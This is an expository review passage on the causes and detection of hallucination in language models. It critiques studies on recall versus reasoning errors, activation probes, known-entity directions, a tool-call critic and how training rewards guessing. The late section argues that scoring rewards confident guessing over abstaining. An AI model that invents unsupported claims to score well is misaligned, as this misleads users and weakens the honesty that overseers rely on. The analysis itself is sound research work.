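A model that passes a fact check may still have failed to recall the fact during the comparison. The short question "Did Albert Einstein receive the Nobel Prize in Physics?" names both the person and the prize. To answer the main question, the model has to work out that Einstein's prizes matter, then recall them after reading a description that otherwise fits him. Calderon and colleagues found that models often give a fact in answer to one question but not another, so this kind of failure would be unsurprising.

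The control condition, which supplied profiles containing the relevant facts, gives the best evidence on this point. With the profiles, six of the eight model settings made no errors, Claude with low thinking went from 699 errors to 5, and DeepSeek V3.2 Chat went from 1,089 to 99. If the models had recalled both facts and compared them wrongly, the profiles would have given them nothing new, and most of the errors should have remained. Most errors in Scientist QA therefore look like recall failures. The 104 errors made with the profiles are better candidates for reasoning failures, although some could be attention failures, because the model may not have used the decisive fact in the prompt.

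Hu and colleagues interpret the results similarly, writing that the models have to "retrieve and apply" the decisive fact. But their general term for the errors, *inference misalignment*, covers both failing to use a fact and weighing it wrongly. These errors need different remedies, since prompting the model to list the relevant facts first should help if it failed to recall them, but not if it is already using them and draws the wrong conclusion.

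The control has two weaknesses. Supplying a profile, like restating evidence, could also help a model that was already using the fact but gave it too little weight. It also turns a question about a person's life into a search for an entry in a list. A narrower control would add only the model's own answers to the two fact checks and compare the effect with that of adding two true but irrelevant sentences about the same scientists.

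Mistakes in the answer key could produce a similar pattern. If a profile omits a degree, a model that remembers the degree will be marked wrong in the names-only condition and right when it reads the profile. This may matter for the ten questions that every model setting got wrong, several of which depend on where a scientist studied. Key mistakes are a less likely explanation for errors where the model passed both fact checks, because the same mistake would normally make it fail one of them too.

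Changing a model's reasoning setting can't show whether it failed to recall facts or to combine them, because thinking helps with both. The model's internal activations might. In a model with public weights, a researcher could train a probe to read from the activations whether a scientist won a given prize, then apply it while the model is making the wrong choice. If the probe doesn't detect Einstein's prize, recall probably failed. If it does, activation patching could test whether strengthening that information changes the choice.

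### Everyday choices with the constraint in the prompt

The car-wash question avoids most of the recall problem. The prompt mentions the car wash, and the model needs only the common knowledge that a car must be there to be washed. Hu and colleagues give no error rate for this question, but they measured the same kind of mistake with the other part of TrapQA, a set of 500 everyday questions with two options each.

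To find tempting wrong answers, the researchers started from a survey in which people gave the first words a cue brought to mind. GPT turned these associations into short scenarios, Claude checked them, and the researchers removed items with two defensible answers or an overly obvious constraint. In one scenario, a maintenance worker at a repair bay needs to read a mower's serial plate and try a new key in its fuel cap. The model has to choose between driving the mower to the bay and walking there without it. In another, a payroll office will scan a toll receipt, but the toll agency needs the original for a refund, so payroll should get the copy.

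Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the wrong answer on 16.2% of the questions, GPT-5.2 on 8.8%, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on 3.6% and DeepSeek's chat model on 36.4%. Of the 500 questions, 211 were missed by at least one model. That share was 59% for questions about testing equipment while it runs and 12% for those about scanning a label attached to an object.

These results show that a model can go wrong even when the prompt contains the decisive information. The everyday questions don't separately test whether the model knows the relevant facts, so the results don't show whether it ignored that information or reasoned badly from it. One could ask the model whether a worker at the bay can read the serial plate of a mower parked elsewhere. If it answers correctly, one could then delete the mention of the plate and the key from the original question, much like replacing "car wash" with "bakery", and see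 whether the model becomes more likely to recommend walking.

The answer key is also less certain here than in Scientist QA. One question is about how to pass a message to a projection operator during a live show, and the preferred answer in the key is to send a chat message rather than walk over and speak. That answer is sensible but a matter of judgement, so a model's answer can differ from the key without being a failure of reasoning.

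### The shortcut theorem

Hu and colleagues explain both kinds of error with a mathematical model in which common associations from training outweigh the decisive fact. A *key* is a feature of the prompt that suggests what the question is about, and a *task* is the relation or rule that the language model applies in response to the key. In the car-wash question, the shortcut key "50 metres" leads to the task of choosing transport by distance. The correct key, "car wash", leads to the task of working out what washing a car requires.

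Let $z$ be the prompt, $y_s$ the shortcut answer and $y^*$ the correct one. Let $\pi$ be how often each pair of key and task occurs in the training text, and let $c_s$ and $c^*$ be the probabilities that the shortcut pair and the correct pair lead to their own answers. The theorem states that

$$\frac{P(y_s\mid z)}{P(y^*\mid z)} \gtrsim \frac{\pi(\text{shortcut})\,c_s}{\pi(\text{correct})\,c^*} \gtrsim 1.$$

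The model is more likely to give the wrong answer than the correct one if the shortcut was more common in training than the correct path and leads to its answer with at least as much confidence. The first condition is part of the definition of a shortcut, and the second is an assumption.

The assumption that does most of the work concerns the prompt. In ordinary Bayesian reasoning, the odds between two explanations after reading a text are

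$$\frac{P(\text{shortcut}\mid z)}{P(\text{correct}\mid z)} = \frac{\pi(\text{shortcut})}{\pi(\text{correct})}\cdot\frac{P(z\mid\text{shortcut})}{P(z\mid\text{correct})}.$$

Suppose the shortcut was 20 times as common in training, but the words of the prompt are 100 times as likely under the correct reading as under the shortcut. The odds are then 20 to 100, so the correct reading is five times as likely. The theorem assumes that the prompt does not change the balance between the two candidates, which sets the last factor to 1 and leaves odds of 20 to 1 for the shortcut. It therefore assumes what needed explaining, which is why the decisive words in the prompt fail to change that balance.

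The proof has another gap. It drops a factor from the task part of the ratio because the factor is bounded and doesn't depend on the prompt. Suppose the shortcut task accounts for 90% of the shortcut key's appearances in training, the correct task accounts for 5% of the correct key's, and neither key ever appears with the other's task. The ratio of these frequencies is 18 to 1 in favour of the shortcut task. But the theorem assumes that only these two tasks are possible, so each key leads to its own task with certainty and the true ratio is 1. The dropped factor is 1/18, which cancels the shortcut task's entire advantage.

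A more general version in the appendix is less circular because it lets the prompt raise or lower the weight of each path by up to a factor $B$. The shortcuts are sure to outweigh the correct paths if their combined advantage from training exceeds $B^2$. With $B = 10$, they would need to be more than 100 times as common for this guarantee to hold. Testing this version would require values for $B$ and for the training frequencies, but Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they could observe neither the frequencies nor the models' internal weighting of the paths.

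The paper did test a simpler version of the idea, that models prefer the more famous scientist. Its fame score combines the length, page views and external links of each scientist's Wikipedia page. The wrong candidate was the more famous one in 61.3% of the questions, but the models erred less often in those cases in all eight settings. GPT-5.2 with high thinking was wrong 8.2% of the time when the wrong candidate was more famous and 13.5% of the time otherwise. For Claude with low thinking, the figures were 17.4% and 34.2%.

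Hu and colleagues infer that the shortcut is an association with a particular award or institution, not a preference for famous names. A simpler explanation is that models recall facts about popular subjects more easily, so when the wrong candidate is famous, they are more likely to recall the fact that rules that person out.

The fact checks also fit this account. When a model passed only one of the two checks, it made more errors if it had missed the fact that ruled out the wrong candidate. For GPT-5.2 with high thinking, the error rate was 46% in those cases and 32% when it had missed the fact about the right candidate. Hu and colleagues take this as support for their theory, but sound reasoning would produce the same difference. Knowing that Einstein won the prize settles the question, but knowing that Witten didn't win it leaves open whether Einstein did.

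### Categories built into the questions

Another approach is to write separate questions for each type of failure. *PRISM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts 9,448 items covering 65 tasks into four categories. A *knowledge error* means the model has stored wrong or outdated information, and *knowledge missing* means it lacks the information. In a *reasoning error*, the model has the necessary facts but combines them badly. In an *instruction-following error*, it breaks an explicit requirement of the prompt, such as a word limit.

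Wu and colleagues tested 24 models. For five of them, the table shows the percentage of the available score lost in each category.

| Model | Knowledge error | Knowledge missing | Reasoning error | Instruction-following error | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13.80 | 6.35 | 19.68 | 15.77 | 13.90 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.31 | 12.80 | 17.19 | 10.85 | 14.29 |
| GPT-5.2 | 17.83 | 5.57 | 24.67 | 15.35 | 15.85 |
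| DeepSeek V3.2 | 17.99 | 7.94 | 28.31 | 14.31 | 17.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 25.53 | 14.04 | 54.50 | 23.36 | 29.36 |

Reasoning had the highest rate for 23 of the 24 models, but the rates depend on how hard the questions are, and the reasoning questions include problems from sources such as the International Mathematical Olympiad. The result therefore doesn't show that bad reasoning is the main cause of ungrounded claims.

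More importantly, PRISM categorizes the questions without testing why each model fails them. A language model labeled each question using its reference answer, and human experts then reviewed the items. For reasoning questions, the reviewers were told to assume that the model being tested already had any background knowledge it needed. If a model fails a geometry problem because it can't recall a theorem, PRISM therefore counts a reasoning error. Checking whether each model knows the facts each question requires, as TrapQA does, would show how often that assumption holds.

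Wu and colleagues' definition of a reasoning error overlaps with attention failure. It includes failing to find scattered information in a long text, but a model that never used the information has had an attention failure. Summarising, simplifying and extracting information from dialogue make up 1,117 of the 2,995 reasoning questions. The category for missing knowledge includes questions about invented people and events, which no model could know, so a model can only score well on these by recognising that it has no answer. GPT-5.2's low rate of 5.57% in this category therefore partly reflects its tendency to decline to invent facts, rather than how much it knows.

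One experiment suggests that the categories measure different abilities. Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B further on worked solutions to school maths problems. Its error rate on PRISM's maths questions fell from 95% to 89%, while knowledge errors rose from 43% to 67% and instruction-following errors from 35% to 62%. Errors on the missing-knowledge questions also rose, from 12% to 30%, which may be because the model abstained less often. But training a small model on one narrow kind of text can damage its other abilities in many ways, so the result doesn't show that each category isolates a single cause.

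### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HalluGuard*, try to separate the causes mathematically. They represent each answer as a point in a space where similar meanings lie close together. Let $u^*$ be the correct answer, $u$ the answer the model gave, and $\bar{u}$ the average of all the answers it might give. Then

$$\lVert u^*-u\rVert \leq \lVert u^*-\bar{u}\rVert + \lVert u-\bar{u}\rVert.$$

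They call the distance from the correct answer to the average the *data-driven* part of the risk, and attribute it to flawed or incomplete training data. The distance from the average to the model's answer is the *reasoning-driven* part, which they attribute to instability while the model is writing.

The inequality is the triangle inequality, which holds for any three points, so it can't show that either part has a particular cause. The two parts separate the model's consistent errors from its inconsistent ones, a distinction statisticians call bias and variance.

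The labels can be badly wrong if we treat numerical answers as points on a line. Suppose a model always solves 2x = 8 as x = 3. Its average answer is off by 1 and its answers never vary, so the error counts as entirely data-driven, although the model reasoned incorrectly. Now suppose a model doesn't know that someone was born in 1943, and guesses 1933 half the time and 1953 the other half. The average is exactly right and every answer is 10 years away from it, so the error counts as entirely reasoning-driven, although the model lacks the fact.

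Zeng and colleagues can't compute these distances in practice, because the correct answer is unknown when a detector runs. Their detector uses a matrix $\mathcal{K}$ that records how similarly different inputs respond to small changes in the model's weights (the *neural tangent kernel*). The score is

$$\det(\mathcal{K}) + \log\sigma_{\max} - \log\kappa^2,$$

where $\sigma_{\max}$ measures how much a small disturbance can grow from one step of writing to the next, and $\kappa$ is the ratio of the matrix's largest eigenvalue to its smallest. By their account, a large determinant is a good sign and a large $\sigma_{\max}$ is a bad one, yet both raise the score. This makes it hard to interpret a high total as a sign of either kind of failure.

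As evidence that the terms track different causes, the paper reports correlations on two tests. The determinant had a correlation of 0.84 on SQuAD, which the paper treats as a test of facts, and 0.42 on the maths test MATH-500. The other two terms together had correlations of 0.39 on SQuAD and 0.88 on MATH-500. But SQuAD supplies a passage containing the answer, so a wrong answer there is more likely to come from misreading the passage than from gaps in the training data. The correlations show that the terms respond differently to two kinds of test, but not that they identify two causes.

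The detector may still be useful for finding errors. On RAGTruth, with answers from the model QwQ-32B, it reached an AUROC of 0.846, compared with 0.777 for the best of the 11 other methods Zeng and colleagues tested. Using its score to steer Qwen2.5-Math-7B towards more promising solutions raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 72.7% to 81.0%.

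## Whether models already separate grounded from ungrounded statements

Detectors that read a model's internal activity can pick out many ungrounded claims. It is tempting to conclude that the model itself could already tell which of its claims had nothing behind them. That conclusion combines three claims, which need different evidence:

- The difference is *readable*, meaning that a probe can recover it from the activations. To show this, the probe has to work on new material and beat simple cues such as the length of an answer or the fame of its subject.
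- The model *uses* the difference when it writes. To show this, an experimenter has to strengthen or remove the signal and see the model's behaviour change, by more than an equally large change in a random direction would cause.
- The model can *report* the difference when asked. Correct reports are not enough, because the model may be judging the text as any other reader would. Its reports should also change when the experimenter alters the signal and leaves the text alone.

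Information can be readable but unused, as when Karim and colleagues' probe recovered "apple" from runs in which the model answered "banana".

Most of the studies also label answers as right or wrong rather than grounded or ungrounded, so they count a lucky guess as right even though nothing the model learned supports it.

### Probes for truthfulness

Early truthfulness probes mostly read the activations at the last token of a statement or answer. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) found a stronger signal at the *exact answer tokens*, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut. The table shows AUROC for detecting wrong answers from Mistral-7B-Instruct. Winobias tests whether a model can work out whom a pronoun refers to.

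| Detector | TriviaQA | Winobias | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest logit among the exact answer tokens | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the last token of the answer | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Probe at the exact answer tokens | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

A probe applied at the end of the question, before the model has written an answer, can only predict whether the model tends to get such questions right. On TriviaQA, this probe still achieves most of the best probe's improvement over guessing. Part of the apparent truth signal may therefore reflect how hard the question is.

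Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to select the one it rated most likely to be correct. This raised accuracy on all three tasks. Differences in question difficulty can't explain the gain, because the candidates all answer the same question. The gains reached 30 to 40 points on some groups of questions where the model showed no preference for the right answer. The overall gain is safer evidence than these larger gains, because some of the groups consist of questions the model usually gets wrong, where any other way of choosing an answer has plenty of room to improve accuracy.

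The probes did not transfer well. Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on each of ten datasets and tested it on the others. Most scores were initially above 0.5, partly because the scoring rule turned an AUROC of 0.40 into 0.60 in case truth was encoded the other way round in the new dataset. After they subtracted the score achievable from the logits alone, little was left except between tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. They conclude that models have several signals of correctness for different skills and no universal one.

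These experiments read activations without changing them. They support the claim that correctness is partly readable, and leave open whether the model uses it.

### Recognising a name

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, did intervene. They used *sparse autoencoders*, small networks that rewrite each activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions $d_j$ from a large dictionary:

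$$x \approx b + \sum_j a_j d_j,$$

where $b$ is a constant vector and most of the strengths $a_j$ are zero. The hope is that each direction stands for something a person can recognise.

Researchers asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, songs and cities. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. For each direction, they calculated the share of known names and the share of unknown names on which it was active, and used the difference to find directions for each group. Across all four types, some directions were active almost only on known names or almost only on unknown ones. One direction for unknown names was active on "Michael Joordan" and on the invented film "20 Angry Men".

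To test whether the model uses these directions, the researchers added one of them to the residual stream at the name and the tokens that close the user's message:

$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha d.$$

On 100 questions about unknown names, adding the "unknown" direction made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refuse almost every time, while adding the "known" direction made it refuse slightly less often. With the "known" direction added, the model invented facts about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it had declined to discuss before.

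The added vector was about twice as long as the activations it was added to. An intervention that large shows what the direction can do, but not that it has the same effect at its normal strength. When Ferrando and colleagues altered every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream so that none could write along the "unknown" direction, refusals fell sharply, so the direction does contribute to refusals in ordinary use. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

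The same directions affect recall. In Gemma 2 2B, certain attention heads carry facts about a name to the end of the prompt. Adding the "unknown" direction reduced these heads' attention to the name, even when the name was known to the model, and adding the "known" direction increased it.

Anthropic's researchers reported a similar mechanism in Claude in 2025. A circuit for declining to answer is active by default, and features for known entities switch it off. They suggest that many hallucinations occur when these features switch the circuit off by mistake, for example when a name is familiar but the model lacks the requested fact.

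That would explain why a model can use this signal and still make ungrounded claims. The signal reflects whether the model recognises a name, not whether it has the facts to support a particular claim. A model may recognise a chemist but have no record of her university, and recognising her removes its tendency to decline to answer.

Even a signal for whether a question has an answer may not determine whether the model declines to answer it. The forum post *Abstention geometry: knowledge and behaviour are dissociable* reports that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct encodes this signal separately from its tendency to abstain.

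### Recall or truth

If the signal tracks recognition, it should fail when a model draws on something it has learned and gets the answer wrong. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that this is what happens. Text about Barack Obama often mentions Chicago, so a model may write that he was born there. The process resembles correct recall, because in both cases the model draws on a strong association with the name. (The paper's own example of a correct completion, that Obama studied in Chicago, looks like a case of the same error, since he taught there.)

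They asked Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B to complete 12,293 factual sentences. For each wrong answer, they blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how much the model's output probabilities shifted. If the shift was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error an *associated hallucination*. Otherwise they called it *unassociated*, as when a model names Portland as the birthplace of someone it has no information about.

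The next table shows how well several detectors separated each kind of error from correct answers (AUROC).

| Detector | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token's state | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
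| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

The last row requires no access to the model. Page views detect unassociated errors nearly as well as the hidden states do, so a probe's success on these errors could come mostly from the subject's popularity. Popularity doesn't help detect associated errors, which mostly concern well-known subjects.

Associated errors made up 16% of Llama's mistakes overall and about 29% among the most popular subjects, which users probably ask about more often. Similarly, when Orgad and colleagues trained probes to recognise different patterns of error, the AUROC was 0.84–0.90 for questions on which the model gave many different answers, but only 0.59–0.67 for questions on which it kept giving the same wrong answer.

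Cheang and colleagues also tried to train the models to refuse. After training on unassociated errors, Llama refused 82% of new questions that led to errors of that kind. It refused only 28% of questions that led to associated errors, so it was no more likely to refuse these than questions it had previously answered correctly, of which it refused 29.5%. Training on associated errors instead raised the 28% only to 33%.

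The overlap comes partly from how the errors were labelled. An error counts as associated only if it depends on the subject's name more than the average correct answer does, so the labelling selects errors that resemble strong recall. Cheang and colleagues reply that associated errors also resembled correct answers when they disrupted the state at the name or at the last token, which the labelling had not used. But these states are the two ends of the route they had blocked, so an answer that changes a great deal when the route is blocked will probably also change when either end is disrupted.

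The results also don't fully support the strongest claim, that hidden states reflect recall and not truth. An AUROC of 0.69 is too low to rely on but well above chance. Orgad and colleagues' test with 30 answers to the same question is stronger evidence against the claim, because the subject's popularity is the same for every answer. Still, the correct answer may have been the one the model recalled most strongly. A test that separates recall from truth would need questions where the model's strongest association is wrong. For example, if a model usually says Obama was born in Chicago, the test would check whether the probe still scores Honolulu higher.

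Whether a model recalls a fact is also close to whether its claim is grounded. If a model guesses a birthplace it has no stored fact about, the claim is ungrounded even if the guess is right, and a recall signal would correctly flag it. The signal fails when the model has stored something that doesn't support the claim.

### A signal in the answer alone

In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) offer the partial reply that a truthfulness signal can come from more than one place. They trained probes on 12 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using four sets of factual questions. They then blocked attention from later tokens to the key words of the question, such as "capital" and "South Carolina". They called a case *question-anchored* if this changed the probe's prediction and *answer-anchored* if it didn't.

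Deleting the question shifted the probe's estimates substantially in question-anchored cases and hardly at all in answer-anchored ones, where the probe was therefore relying on the answer's text alone. This supported the division. Question-anchored cases also had higher accuracy and more popular subjects. Luo and colleagues conclude that the signal comes from the link between question and answer when the model has the knowledge, and from the answer itself when it doesn't.

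The pattern could also arise if blocking the question makes the probe classify almost any answer as wrong. Its "right" classifications would then flip while its "wrong" ones stayed the same, so question-anchored cases would mostly be answers it had classified as right. That alone would make them more accurate and more popular. Comparing the two groups separately for answers classified as right and answers classified as wrong would show how much of the pattern remains.

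The result does not directly answer Cheang and colleagues, because it does not show that either signal separates associated errors from facts. But it does raise a problem for claims of self-knowledge, because a probe that can classify an answer without the question may be using features of the wording that any reader could see.

### Invented details in tool calls

Truth is hard to separate from support in questions about facts. It is easier to separate with tool-using agents, which are models that act by calling software. A call to book a flight, for example, has parameters such as the destination and the date. If the user says only "I want to fly to Sydney" and the agent fills in a date, the date is ungrounded even if it is the one the user wanted.

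*Actionable Hallucination Detection* (Vijayvargiya and Lokesh, 2026) introduces the Latent Critic, a detector for such details. To produce training data, a large model played a user who reveals a request bit by bit and keeps a record of which parameters the conversation has specified. A parameter counts as ungrounded if the agent fills it in before the conversation has specified it. These automatic labels agreed with human judgement 89% of the time, and a human annotator corrected the test sets.

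The critic is a *low-rank adapter*, a small set of extra weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. It works in four steps:

1. The original model, Qwen3-4B in the main experiments, writes the tool call.
2. The same model with the adapter switched on processes the same tokens in parallel. The system ignores its predictions at this stage.
3. When the call is complete, the system appends a special marker.
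4. The adapted model then writes a short verdict, such as "ungrounded: date".

Training rewarded only the marker and the verdict, so the adapter could change the internal states in whatever way made invented parameters easier to identify, and it did not have to generate good tool calls itself.

The table compares AUROC on familiar kinds of task, though with new tools, and on a different collection of real-world tools.

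| Detector | Familiar tasks | Different collection |
|---|---|---|
| Latent Critic | 0.966 | 0.925 |
| Linear probe on the adapted states | 0.944 | 0.915 |
| Separate model trained to judge the text | 0.915 | 0.884 |
| Two-layer probe on the original states | 0.808 | 0.678 |
| Linear probe on the original states | 0.782 | 0.616 |
| Word matching | 0.670 | 0.731 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.639 | 0.460 |

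The comparison is not perfectly even, because the critic and the separate judge also had to handle calls to the wrong tool, which the researchers excluded when scoring the entropy methods and the probe on the original states.

Word matching checks whether a parameter's value appears in the conversation. It does poorly because about half of the invented values also appear there in some other role, while about a quarter of the grounded ones do not appear verbatim. Semantic entropy, which relies on variation between sampled answers, was little better than guessing on familiar tasks and slightly worse than guessing on the others. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh attribute this to the agent inventing values confidently. If it fills in the same plausible date every time, the samples agree and the error looks certain.

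They describe the critic as amplifying a signal that the model already has. The results for the original states give this only limited support. A linear probe on those states scores 0.782, but 0.616 on the different collection, so the original model separates grounded from invented parameters only roughly. The critic's training may have strengthened a faint signal, or it may have taught the adapted model to compare the call with the conversation. The separate judge, which received only text, scored only about 0.04 to 0.05 lower than the critic after the same training. With another base model, Llama-xLAM-2-8B, the critic scored 0.649 on the different collection and the judge 0.630.

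Vijayvargiya and Lokesh offer activation patching as causal evidence. They took the critic's state at the marker from a call with an invented parameter and copied it into a run with a grounded call. In late layers, this made the critic write "ungrounded" 96% of the time. But the critic computes its verdict from that state, so copying it near the end of the network is close to copying the verdict. The experiment shows where the critic forms its judgement, but not that the original model used any such signal when it filled in the date.

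The timing of the signal is more informative. The critic gave "ungrounded" an average probability of 20% before the call, 16% after the tool's name, and 95% after the name of the ungrounded parameter. A system could therefore stop the agent before it invents the value. But by then the call includes a date parameter even though nobody in the conversation has mentioned a date, so a careful reader would notice the problem too.

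### Whether the critic's verdict helped the agent

Vijayvargiya and Lokesh then let the critic block calls. In one version, the agent received a general message that the system had blocked the call because of a hallucination. In the other, the message also named the invented parameter. The table gives percentages on familiar tasks.

| Condition | Executed parameters that were correct | Required parameters executed | Tasks completed | Grounded calls wrongly blocked |
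|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 49.7 | 54.8 | 16.4 | – |
| General message | 66.1 | 41.9 | 20.3 | 9.4 |
| Message naming the parameter | 69.8 | 54.4 | 22.1 | 2.9 |

Blocking alone made the agent safer but less productive, because the agent often retried with another guess. Naming the parameter restored the lost productivity. Most of the improvement in the share of tasks completed came from blocking. Naming the parameter added a further 1.8 points, which is about the size of the margins of error.

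After a block, the agent recovered in 37% of cases when the message named the parameter and in 24% when it didn't. On the different collection, the share of correct parameters rose from 52.5% to 66.8%, but the agent completed only about 2% of tasks in any condition, mainly because of other weaknesses.

The feedback therefore helped, mainly by stopping bad actions. But the judgement came from a trained critic outside the agent's normal processing, so the improvement does not show that the agent could already make that judgement itself.

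### Reading text that another model wrote

Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, tested a detector that uses the activations of a second model, the *observer*, instead of those of the model that wrote the response. The observer reads the supplied documents, the question and the finished response. The researchers average its middle-layer states over the response's tokens, reduce the result to 512 numbers and train a linear probe on them to predict whether the response contains anything unsupported.

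They trained the probe on 15,090 human-labelled responses from RAGTruth and tested it on 2,700 others. The AUROC was between 0.879 and 0.894 with four observer models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. The responses came from six models, including GPT-4, whose activations outsiders can't read.

Pooling responses from different writers somewhat inflates the scores. GPT-4 made unsupported claims in 9% of its responses and Mistral-7B in 56%, so a probe could score better just by recognising Mistral's style. The best observer's AUROC was 0.857 when measured separately for each writer and then averaged. Response length had less influence. Length alone gave an AUROC of 0.664, but comparing only responses of similar length lowered the best probe's score only from 0.894 to 0.881. Leaving one writer out of the training data lowered the score by at most about 0.02.

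These results weaken the usual argument that a successful probe shows the writer knew which of its statements were grounded. Probes can distinguish grounded from ungrounded text using the writer's activations, but they can also do so using the activations of an observer that only read the text. Any model that represents the document and the response well enough will probably represent some of the mismatch between them. The writer also reads its own text, and its probe may succeed for that reason alone.

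A transformer's activations depend only on its weights and the text so far, so a model that later reads its own answer after the same prompt passes through essentially the same states as when it wrote the answer. These states contain no private record of the writing, so any advantage the model has over an observer has to come from its weights, including the facts stored in them.

This advantage may be small for claims about a supplied document, because the observer can see both the document and the claim. It could be large for claims from memory, because the text doesn't show whether the writer had stored the fact. Rathmayr and colleagues tested only responses to supplied documents, so their findings do not undermine Ferrando and colleagues' interventions on known names. Even for claims from memory, though, outside information can be very useful, as the 0.87 from page views showed.

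A fair test of self-knowledge would train one probe on the internal states of the model that wrote the responses and another on those of a model that only read them, using the same responses and labels. Only the amount by which the first probe outperformed the second would count as evidence. Rathmayr and colleagues did not run this comparison. For memory, the best test cases would be facts that one model has stored and the other has not, because a fact's popularity could not then predict both models' errors.

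Like other probes, these transfer unevenly. Without further training, they scored 0.837–0.943 on questions from another dataset, HaluEval, but 0.682–0.804 on its dialogues and 0.643–0.704 on its summaries. RAGTruth contains no dialogues, which may explain the lower dialogue scores, but it does contain summaries. The lower summary scores may mean that the probes partly learned what RAGTruth's annotators counted as unsupported, and not only whether the text had support.

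### What the models say when asked

Rathmayr and colleagues also asked each observer directly whether any part of the response lacked support. The observers' answers had AUROCs from 0.418 to 0.728, each at least 0.166 below the probe on the same model's states. Orgad and colleagues also found that models did worse than the probe when judging their own answers. Mistral-7B-Instruct's best score was 0.74 on TriviaQA, where the probe scored 0.85. The gap was wider on maths (0.60 against 0.92) and Winobias (0.45 against 0.92).

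This gap suggests that the activations contain more than the model can put into words. But the comparison favoured the observer's probe, which had learned from thousands of labelled examples, while the question was a single untested prompt with no examples. Llama 3.1 8B's score of 0.418, worse than guessing, probably reflects a poor match between the model and the prompt. The Latent Critic shows that training can close much of the gap, since its written verdicts score slightly higher than a probe on its own states. However, it was trained to make this distinction, so its results are weak evidence of what the original model could have reported.

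Ferrando and colleagues come closest to directly testing a model's report of what it knows, because they changed the internal signal without changing the text. They asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew a given player, film, song or city, and compared the logits for "Yes" and "No". Without intervention, the model favoured "Yes" even for unknown names. Adding the "unknown" direction to a known name shifted the answer towards "No", and adding the "known" direction to an unknown name shifted it further towards "Yes".

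The shift was slight, whereas adding the same "unknown" direction had made the model refuse almost every factual question. In this model, recognising a name has a much larger effect on whether the model answers than on what it says about its own knowledge. Its reply to "Are you sure?" may therefore be a less reliable sign of whether it knows the answer than the internal signal that determined whether it answered.

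## How training rewards guessing

A model can invent a birthday for a person even when it has an internal signal that the name is unfamiliar. One explanation is that its training rewarded guessing.

Training has two main stages. In *pretraining*, developers adjust the weights so that the model predicts the next token well across a huge collection of text, which produces a *base model*. In *post-training*, they refine the base model, often by scoring its responses and making the high-scoring kinds more likely. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that pretraining leads to false statements even if all the text is true, and that these statements survive post-training because most tests give "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer.

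### Writing text and judging it

The argument about pretraining compares writing with a yes/no task, in which a model has to say whether a piece of text is valid. Half of the test examples are valid texts from the training distribution, and half are random picks from a set $E$ of plausible errors. Any language model can do this task if we count a text as accepted when the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. Let $V$ be the set of valid texts, $\text{err}$ the share of errors in what the model writes, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ its error rate on the yes/no task (for "is it valid"). Then

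$$\text{err} \geq 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

The last term, $\delta$, is a weak measure of calibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the texts it accepts and the share of the training distribution that those texts make up. Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small, because when the gap is large, rescaling those probabilities could lower the training loss.

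The factor of 2 applies whether the model fails the yes/no task by accepting errors or by rejecting valid texts. An error that the model accepts makes up only $1/(2|E|)$ of the test but more than $1/|E|$ of what the model writes. When a calibrated model rejects valid texts, it still has to put the same total probability below the threshold as the training distribution does. The few valid texts there can hold only a little of that probability, so the rest falls on errors.

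Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, while the training text always gives the date. There are two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 errors. Each date gets a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects all of them, including the right one. It therefore gets half of the yes/no test wrong, and the lower bound on its error rate is 1 − 2/364 ≈ 0.995. The model gives a wrong date 364 times in 365, an error rate of about 0.997.

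A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would match the training text so badly that the mismatch term $\delta$ would cancel the lower bound on errors. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the claim that all language models must hallucinate. They argue that errors result from fitting text closely and that post-training could remove them.

### Facts that appear once

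Arbitrary facts such as birthdays are the hardest case because no pattern predicts them. For these facts, Kalai and colleagues derive a bound from the *singleton rate* $\text{sr}$, the share of training examples that state a fact found nowhere else in the training data. With $N$ examples and at least $K$ wrong answers to each question, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

$$\text{err} \geq \text{sr} - \frac{2}{K} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta.$$

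The model may well have stored the facts it saw only once, but the number of such facts helps estimate how many it never saw, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species she has seen only once, the chance that her next sighting is a new species is about 20%.

Kalai and colleagues conclude that if 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The 20% bound is a good approximation only for very large collections of examples. For a perfectly calibrated model, the correction terms reduce it to about 8% with a million examples and about 19% with a billion.

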